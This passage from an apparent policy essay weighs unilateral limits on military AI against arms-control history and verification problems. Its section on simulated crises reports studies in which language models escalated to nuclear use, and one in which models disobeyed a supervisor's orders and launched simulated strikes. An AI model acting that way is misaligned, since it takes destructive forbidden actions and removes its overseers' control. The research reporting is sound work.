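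The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, improving the identification of friendly aircraft and improving the links between batteries. The Army changed its software, procedures and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the training still fell short. In his view, automation had left operators to monitor the system, which people do badly during long quiet periods, and routine drills did not prepare them for unusual cases. If he is right, requiring a person to approve each shot achieves little unless the Army also pays to train operators well enough to know when to refuse. The United States could make all these changes without asking any rival to do the same.

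### Allies and the law

The evidence that unreliable weapons drive away a state's allies is weaker. Britain stayed in the coalition after the Tornado was lost. In September 2024 it suspended about 30 of its 350 licences for arms exports to Israel, citing a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of the law of war. But it largely exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, because they went through a supply programme shared by many countries. So allies may withhold help because of how a state fights, but may keep supplying the items that matter most. Britain's decision was not about autonomy, so it is only indirect evidence on military AI.

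The legal argument for a limit does not depend on what rivals do. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians even if its enemy does not, so using a weapon that cannot make this distinction is unlawful. In practice, the consequences for a state that uses one depend on whether its own courts, legislature or allies respond. A government that expects no response will see little risk in breaking the law.

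### Language models in simulated crises

No state has let AI run a war, so researchers have tested escalation by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

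The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear move, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

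GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. An army that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have expected a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The states were fictional, some prompts included a warning to a leader that an opportunity might not come again, and no humans played the same games for comparison.

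*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and use itself in less than 2 percent. These models answered single multiple-choice questions, whereas Payne's competed to win over many turns against an opponent that was also escalating. The gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent shows how much test design matters, and neither figure predicts what a model would do in a real headquarters.

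The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to use one as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from settings that allowed considerable randomness. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another too.

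Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could launch a nuclear strike on a defenceless opponent, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in 68 to 100 percent of runs in every language and scenario. In this game, launching guaranteed victory, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win. A high launch rate may therefore reflect obedience to a bad instruction as much as aggression.

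A commander would worry more about a model that escalated against orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues. In that study, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning ability did not remove the problem.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think such findings have caused too much alarm. They ran a wargame with eight imaginary nations played by a small model, Mistral-7B, which had little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national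 security are premature.

Elbaum and Panter's result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and ten runs per treatment, and it depends on users choosing the right settings and writing the right prompt. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended contests with other models, which exploited its restraint. The experiments give a state good reason not to let a model decide whether to use force, especially nuclear weapons, but less reason to stop officers from asking a model for options that the officers will then check.

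### Does giving up rules buy security?

The case for dropping limits usually assumes that speed makes a country safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls giving up limits for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

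He argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. He attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers changing jobs. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment, as environmental standards did for electric cars. He expects deregulation to make disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce, and eventually to push states into deploying AI they cannot control.

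Abiri writes mainly about regulating AI developers, and his argument applies only partly to weapons. Software can spread in months, but building drone factories and training crews takes longer. Good rules may speed up a company's work, but requiring a weapon to wait for approval deliberately slows it down in battle. His evidence on the spread of software still helps the case for some limits, because if latecomers can catch up quickly, a state loses less by waiting until a new capability works properly before adopting it.

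Abiri cites an opposing view from Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who wrote in a January 2025 commentary, *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage*, that it is critical for American technological superiority that breakthroughs happen in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg go further and want the country to move as fast as possible. Defenders of speed can also argue that a temporary lead can be useful. A country whose rival copies each advance within six months can stay six months ahead if it keeps advancing, and six months is a long time in a war. The White House's interest in Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was blacklisting the company suggests that officials value even a temporary lead.

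Another objection is that many of the dangers Abiri describes would remain if only one country regulated, because terrorists or propagandists could use a model from the other. His argument that both countries would be safer with regulation is therefore much stronger than his advice that "the only way to win this game is not to play".

### Jamming, missile defence and a rival that accepts mistakes

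The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence against requiring a person to control a weapon until it hits. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army needs 50 to 100 drones to hit ten targets without autonomous navigation and about 13 to 15 with it. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even half the improvement would be hard to give up.

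With much of this technology, a person still chooses the target. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows it on the final approach after the signal fails. Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag. Under jamming, a rule requiring a continuous radio link would therefore be a serious military handicap, but a rule requiring a person to choose the target would be a handicap only where the pilot loses contact before seeing the target.

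Missile defence leaves even less time for human approval. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying five metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 850 metres per second it takes just over 30. The crew must detect, identify and hit it within that time, and several missiles may arrive together. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automatic anti-missile gun was on standby.

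A rival that accepts more errors may also win. In the First World War, infantry advanced close behind a moving line of their own side's shellfire. Some shells fell short and killed some of them, but commanders accepted this because soldiers who lagged behind gave the enemy time to return to their machine guns. An army might accept autonomous drones that sometimes hit its own vehicles for the same reason. If the errors mostly kill foreign civilians and the rival's government does not care, it has less to lose by dropping the limit than a more scrupulous opponent would.

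### Sorting five limits

The table applies these arguments to five possible limits. The verdicts are judgements, because no military has published the error rates and combat gains needed to calculate them.

| Limit | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| No fielding before testing | Worth keeping alone | A desperate war in which delay costs more than failures |
| A human decision on nuclear launch | Worth keeping alone | A small arsenal that a surprise attack could destroy |
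| Human approval of each strike | Prisoner's dilemma under heavy jamming; worth keeping alone for planned strikes | Communications that an enemy cannot jam |
| No autonomous targeting of people | Conditional | Much better or worse recognition of civilians and surrendering soldiers |
| No autonomy in missile defence | Closest to a prisoner's dilemma, but not worth having even if the rival agrees | Airspace crowded with friendly aircraft |

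Testing is normally a safeguard, but it becomes a limit when a weapon must pass before it can enter service. A rival that skips testing gets weapons sooner, but its troops will discover the faults in combat. The Patriot's failures suggest that basic testing in realistic conditions is worth the delay. This is less certain for a testing programme that takes years, since a state under attack may learn faster by using a weapon cautiously at the front.

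The case for keeping nuclear launch a human decision is the strongest of the five. A country with missile submarines that can survive a first strike does not need to retaliate within minutes, so it gains little from automation, while a mistake could destroy it. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. However, Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A country that fears losing its leaders and its small arsenal in one attack might find that credibility tempting.

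Whether human approval of each strike is worth keeping depends on how much time the attacker has. When officers plan to bomb a building the next day, they can check whether it is a school at little military cost, and they should do so whatever the enemy does. Where jamming cuts pilots off from their drones before they can see a target, an army that lets its drones search for vehicles on their own may gain a large advantage. If both armies do this, the advantage largely cancels out and both face more accidents, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Fibre-optic drones weaken that conclusion because their pilots can keep control within the cable's range.

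A ban on autonomous attacks on people is harder to classify. A machine can recognise a tank by its shape, but a person's shape does not reveal whether he is a farmer, a wounded soldier or one of the army's own men. While a rival also holds back, the harm from mistaken attacks probably outweighs the weapon's military benefit. If the rival sends drones to hunt infantry, a state that refuses to do the same may lose many more soldiers than its enemy, and the benefit could then outweigh the harm. The limit might still be worth keeping in a city full of civilians, but not on a stretch of front without them.

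Both sides would give up a ban on autonomy in missile defence whatever the other did. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, this would not leave them worse off than if both had kept the ban, because both navies can benefit when their ships survive. Even a treaty with perfect inspection would therefore not make the ban a good idea. A narrower rule could still be worth keeping even if no rival adopted it. Crews could let the system fire automatically during a missile attack, but would have to confirm targets when many friendly aircraft are flying and the enemy has few missiles, as in Iraq in 2003.

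## What happened when states limited other weapons on their own?

A state that adopts a conditional limit first risks that its rival will not follow. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to keep the potential loss small.

### Osgood's small concessions

Osgood called his method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond. If the rival makes a concession in return, the state follows with a larger one, as Basel Peace Office's *Escalation or reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022) explains in applying GRIT to the war there. If the rival exploits the concession, the state retaliates in proportion, so it must always keep the forces it would need to retaliate.

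The two-state model shows when such a trial is worthwhile. Suppose both states have dropped a conditional limit and each scores −5. A state that restores its limit for one round while its rival does not scores −6, a loss of 1 point. If the rival then follows, both score 0, so the state gains 5 points in every later round. With only one later round, the trial is worthwhile if the chance of the rival following is more than one in five. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state loses 2.5 points in the trial and gains 2.5 in each later round of mutual restraint. With ten later rounds, a chance of more than one in ten is enough, provided the rival keeps its limit throughout. A smaller concession risks less but is also weaker evidence of what the state intends.

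Psychologists have tested the method in the laboratory. In Lindskold and Collins's *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each faced one of four programmed strategies meant to pass for a person. The GRIT strategy began with a general statement of intent, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. A competitive strategy made deceptive announcements, and another played tit-for-tat, copying the player's last move. In a review of such experiments the same year, Lindskold concluded that honest announcements followed by cooperative moves tended to increase cooperation. But governments often have to guess what a rival has done, whereas players in these games are told after every round, and a wrong guess may lose a government a war rather than a few points.

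Supporters of GRIT often cite President John F. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The three governments had already been negotiating for years, however, so it is hard to know how much his announcement contributed.

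### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare and confined American biological research to defence. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, kept the chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. In February 1970 he also ended the programme on toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Pentagon then drew up plans to destroy its stocks, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

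Declassified documents suggest that the United States gave up little it wanted. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird himself had asked for a review of the programmes, according to the State Department's guide to the records, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. A briefing paper in Wampler's collection, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), shows that by November Laird favoured keeping only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had sent the White House studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use, and the president's science advisers recommended destroying them. Nixon could also rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and anger over the Vietnam War had made the biological programme a political burden.

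His decision helped break a diplomatic deadlock. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. The Soviet Union dropped that demand in March 1971, and in April 1972 it joined the United States, Britain and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

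The Soviet Union formally followed the United States in renouncing biological weapons, but its leadership had secretly decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a new and much larger programme, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Its scientists tried to genetically engineer bacteria and viruses that would be more useful as weapons than natural strains. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme violated the convention from the time it took effect until the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but Russian officials later went back to claiming that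 it had been purely defensive.

The evidence is much better on what the programme did than on why Soviet leaders wanted it. The relevant Soviet documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relies largely on interviews with former Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. Most of those interviewed agreed that the programme's most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw a weapons programme as the surest way to get it funded. Former colleagues remembered him saying of the party leadership, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. Zilinskas thinks he probably warned officials that the Pentagon would use the new genetics to make deadlier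 germs.

Soviet officials had some grounds to doubt Nixon's promise. His order still allowed work on offensive uses when developing defences required it, and an outsider could hardly tell such work from a weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate committee also revealed that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that such revelations were probably one important motive for the Soviet programme. The decision to found the programme came at least four years before the hearings, so the revelations cannot explain it, but they may have helped the programme's managers justify continuing. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff later wrote that American intelligence had also used a double agent to persuade Moscow that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. If he was right, the United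 States made its own limit less credible.

Of the five cases, this one most supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning that a rival will sign an agreement and cheat. Nixon's restraint and a legally binding treaty did not stop the Soviet programme. But Nixon's choice was wrong only if an American biological arsenal would have made the country safer, and his own defence secretary had not wanted one. The Soviet programme also killed at least 66 of the country's own people in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. The main danger for the United States was complacency, because a government that believed the convention was working had less reason to prepare its hospitals and troops for a biological attack.

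### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for use in battle. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018). Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with largely matching cuts. Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's cuts and extended them somewhat in January 1992.

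Bush followed part of Osgood's method by acting without waiting for a treaty and publicly challenging Moscow to respond. But his opening move was enormous, and he already had good reason to expect Moscow to follow. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified records, found that his initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Bush also telephoned Gorbachev before the speech. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* reports that Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and approved of Bush expressing public optimism about the Soviet response.

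Both men were also giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved, so many American short-range missiles and nuclear shells could only reach countries that were no longer enemies. In August, hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and both governments had reason to fear that Soviet warheads scattered across a disintegrating country might be stolen or seized. Returning those warheads to central storage made the Soviet Union safer whatever the Americans did.

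Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were politically rather than legally binding and that neither side could verify them. The United States relied on intelligence instead. In a briefing reproduced in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*, the CIA examined whether Gorbachev could carry out his proposals and why he had made them. The total American nuclear stockpile fell by 50 percent between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history.

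The later record is less impressive. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, and American estimates have since put Russia's stock at 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads. In 2023 Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would return to sea a kind of weapon that Bush had withdrawn. Even so, both countries removed thousands of weapons within a few years, and a treaty with full inspections might have taken that long just to negotiate.

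### Two moratoriums on testing

Gorbachev had tried restraint before, with less success. On 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

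Foreign governments could tell that Gorbachev was keeping his word to stop nuclear testing, because seismometers detect most underground nuclear explosions from far away. In July 1986 he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Matthew Evangelista's history *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how scientists on both sides arranged this. But the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing to check old warheads and develop new ones, and its officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had completed a busy series of tests just before it stopped. Reagan offered instead to let Soviet experts observe a test in Nevada. Better evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped testing could not change his mind, because he had other objections as well.

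Gorbachev announced another test moratorium on 5 October 1991, in the same speech as his cuts in tactical weapons. This time Congress imposed a moratorium too, in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and Bush reluctantly signed it into law. The limit was the same and about as visible as before, but the rivalry that had made American officials unwilling to accept it had largely ended.

In April 2022 the United States adopted a narrower limit when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Five months earlier a Russian missile had blown up an old Soviet satellite, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. The UN General Assembly endorsed a halt to such tests in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. By the end of 2023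 about three dozen countries had made the same pledge as the United States, most of them members of the European Union.

China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Only those three states and the United States have destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from the earth, so nearly all the countries that followed the United States were giving up something they had never done. Russia and China said they preferred a treaty banning all weapons in space, and complained that the American pledge left the United States free to develop anti-satellite weapons. The pledge did allow it to build interceptors, fire them at empty points in space, and jam an enemy's satellites.

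The pledge was probably worth making anyway, because the United States depends on satellites more than any rival does, and debris from its own tests would endanger them. In the model, c + r was high and g was close to zero. But the pledge has not ended competition in orbit. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which the pledge would not have covered even if Russia had joined it.

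### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention is a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined, so for neighbours that did, the ban was in effect a unilateral limit with respect to their main rival. Finland joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland said two weeks later that it intended to leave too, and its parliament approved the withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18. All five governments gave the six months' notice that the convention requires and said they would still obey the law of war. Their withdrawals took effect between late December 2025 and February 2026.

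These countries had changed their view of the loss from standing alone, the quantity l in the model, though they had learned nothing new about how mines harm civilians. Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and mines are useful to a small army that expects a large one to invade because they slow the invader down. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the convention. Governments facing the same rival can therefore disagree about whether the loss from keeping a limit has become too great. Norway's border with Russia is short and runs through the far north, so its decision may be a poor guide to what Finland or Lithuania should have done.

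### What separated success from failure

| Case | What the adopter gave up | Cost to the adopter | Could rivals see it? | Who followed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | All biological weapons, then toxins | Low | Partly; research for defence looked much like research for attack | Most states on paper, including the Soviet Union | A secret Soviet programme ran until about 1992 |
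| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | All nuclear test explosions | Moderate | Yes, with seismometers | Not the United States | Soviet tests resumed; both powers had halted testing by the end of 1992 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Most shorter-range nuclear weapons | Low for both sides | Only partly, through intelligence | The Soviet Union, within eight days | Very large cuts, with doubts about whether Russia completed them |
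| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Missile tests that destroy a satellite | Low | Yes, because they leave debris | About three dozen states, but not Russia, China or India | Competition moved to other anti-satellite weapons |
| Landmines near Russia, to 2025–26 | Anti-personnel mines | Low at first, high after 2022 | Mostly, since stockpile destruction was public | Most of the world's states, but not Russia | Five states left the treaty |

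The adopters who did best gave up weapons or tests they could do without. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw on a wider range of history and similarly find that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. This would help to explain why states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones. Such evidence may be partly circular, because historians may judge a weapon useless partly because its owner gave it up. The 1969 documents are valuable because officials recorded their low opinion of biological weapons before anyone knew how the decision would turn out.

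Visibility had less effect on whether rivals followed a limit than on cheating. The Soviet test moratorium went unmatched for more than a year, although it was easy to observe. In 1991 both sides made cuts that neither could verify. Seeing a rival keep its limit helps a government that wants to follow, but it does not persuade an unwilling one. Cheating was harder when a limit was easy to observe. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for 20 years, but it could not have hidden a series of large nuclear tests for that long.

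Political conditions at the time explain the contrast between Gorbachev's two test moratoriums better than the weapons themselves do. They also explain the landmine withdrawals, since the mines were much the same in 2012 and 2025. None of the five countries that left the convention was itself at war, but fear of a rival can precede an attack or outlast it.

Reciprocity is also a general pattern in war. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a breach by one side almost always led to breaches by the other, and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying after an opponent broke the rules. Morrow mostly studied rules on conduct in battle, where soldiers immediately suffer the consequences of restraint, so states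 may be more willing to limit what they develop in peacetime than his finding suggests.

Five chosen cases cannot establish how often unilateral limits succeed. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, two successes out of five, counting the debatable outcomes of 1969 and 1991, would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The cases are also famous, involve a few powerful states and are not independent, since Gorbachev features in two of them. States have kept other limits that few people remember, as when Germany recalled its sawback bayonet during the First World War without any agreement. The world learned the details of the Soviet biological programme largely because scientists defected and the Soviet state collapsed. If a state's secret programme were never exposed, its case would look like a success.

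### Do these lessons carry over to software?

The Soviet Union had to build a civilian front for its biological weapons programme. A state that wanted to hide military AI would hardly need one, because companies already develop the models and an army can adapt them in secret. Doubts about hidden weapons can last a long time. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies having biological weapons, but that Western officials are still concerned and that Russia has civilian laboratories whose equipment and expertise could serve a weapons programme. Doubts about military AI should be greater, because a rival can change what software does without building or moving anything, which also makes inspections harder to agree on.

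States can sometimes limit a weapon even when the technology behind it has wide civilian use. Chemistry was already a large civilian industry when states restricted poison gas, and they did not have to restrict dyes and fertilisers. Lamberth and Scharre argue that early limits on industrial weapons such as submarines and gas failed because of how armies and navies used these weapons in war, not because of civilian use. By the same reasoning, a state could forbid software from launching nuclear weapons while its companies sold the same kind of software to banks. It would need to define the forbidden use clearly, which is easier for a nuclear launch than for "AI" in general.

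The lesson about low military value is harder to apply to AI, because its value depends on the use. A ban on automated nuclear launch resembles Nixon's decision, since a country with missile submarines gives up little by accepting it. A rule that a pilot must control a drone until impact looks more like the landmine ban did to Finland, especially for a country whose enemy jams its radios. These judgements may also go out of date quickly. Nixon's advisers assessed natural germs, but within a few years biologists had learned to splice genes, and Soviet planners thought the new methods justified another large investment in biological weapons. AI models now change substantially within a year, so a government that gives up a use because it seems to have little value should expect to reassess that judgement soon. Many armed forces already believe AI will transform war, and Lamberth and Scharre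 think this belief could hinder restraint even if it is wrong.

Osgood's method has a problem with software, because a concession impresses a rival when it is hard to reverse, as Finland's destruction of a million mines was. An air force that disables automatic target selection in its drones can restore it with an update in an afternoon. This makes the concession less risky to try, which is an advantage in the model, but a suspicious rival will give it little weight. Concessions that take longer to undo, such as scrapping the drones or building them without the necessary processors, would be more convincing, but states would lose more by making them if the rival did not respond.

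A software failure could also cause a state to break a limit it meant to keep. In the summer of 1940, Germany and Britain were still avoiding deliberate attacks on each other's cities. In August, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, as Lamberth and Scharre recount. Britain bombed Berlin in return and Hitler ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. An autonomous drone that mistook a bus for a military vehicle could have the same effect, and the government that sent it might be unable to explain for days whether the software had failed or someone had changed the drone's orders. A state that hopes for reciprocity therefore needs weapons reliable enough to keep it from breaking its own limit by accident.

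## Can a rival tell whether a limit is being kept?

A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can have the same airframe, camera, processor and warhead as one that attacks on its own, and differ only in a software setting. According to an article in Lawfare, this is the problem with verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, and the debate about a ban has paid strikingly little attention to it. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the article quotes, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but also proposed research to change that.

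A software update could also make an inspection's findings out of date overnight. If Chinese inspectors confirmed on Monday that an American drone can't fire without a signal from its operator, they would need proof on Tuesday that nobody had changed the code since.

Even if an inspector could confirm that the code had not changed, that would not show whether people were following a rule on human approval. The Israeli officers who described spending about 20 seconds on a target were still approving strikes, so an inspector who checked only the software would have found nothing wrong.

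A limit on how many drones of one type an army owns is easier to check than a limit on what those drones decide. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that it matters, in their account, whether outsiders can distinguish the military use from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is built into civilian industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stays where it is. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets. Large armed drones and launchers are more like the silo, and targeting software is more like the fermenter.

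### Why states refuse inspectors

A state can usually prove that it is keeping a limit by letting its rival inspect, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states agree on so few limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the real obstacle is the other information inspections would give the rival.

In one model, one state might arm secretly, and another watches it and can respond by arming or going to war. If the chance of detecting a breach in a given period is below some minimum, the first state gains by cheating. More inspection raises that chance, but it also shows the watching state where its rival is weak. Above some maximum chance of detection, the watching state does better to exploit that knowledge than to honour the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If satellites and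 spies can reach the minimum by themselves, the states can do without inspectors.

In the model, if inspections revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would reveal a breach at once, so the other state could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, and both would have saved the cost of arming until then.

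A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating, because a state that is keeping the limit but has other secrets would also refuse. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and some of the buildings inspectors wanted to search were palaces where he lived. He had good reason to fear for his safety, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Before the 2003 war, senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

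Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them in the open and spies could count them. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Britain opposed the inspections that France wanted, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. They settled for close monitoring of a single missile plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device used for the treaty, which measured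 neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, since the two looked the same from outside. They point out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do.

Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and others with intensive verification.

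Openness and security conflict severely for drones, because an inspection that proves a drone waits for approval could also show a rival how to defeat it. The code that controls approval may sit beside the code that recognises tanks, and anyone who reads both can work out which paint or decoy will fool the drone. An inspector might also learn which radio frequencies to jam.

Critics can object that the theory gives too little weight to domestic politics, which earlier scholars considered the main barrier to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. Another weakness is that inspectors in the model sometimes miss a breach but never report a false one, whereas a software fault could easily look like a deliberate breach. An outside body could in principle see everything and report only whether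 a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason not to.

### What outsiders can see

States also watch each other without permission. The table lists six kinds of evidence, with limits that each could help to confirm.

| What outsiders can observe | Limit it could help confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power use | A cap on training very large models | Software that runs on a drone's own small processor |
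| Purchases | A cap on the number of drones or launchers of one type | How troops set them before a strike |
| Exercises | A rule that one operator controls only a few weapons | A mode that the force turns off when others may be watching |
| Doctrine and published rules | The existence of a rule, and who may waive it | Secret rules, and whether troops obey the public ones |
| Communication links | A rule that weapons stay in contact with an operator | What the operator decided, and any link through optical fibre |
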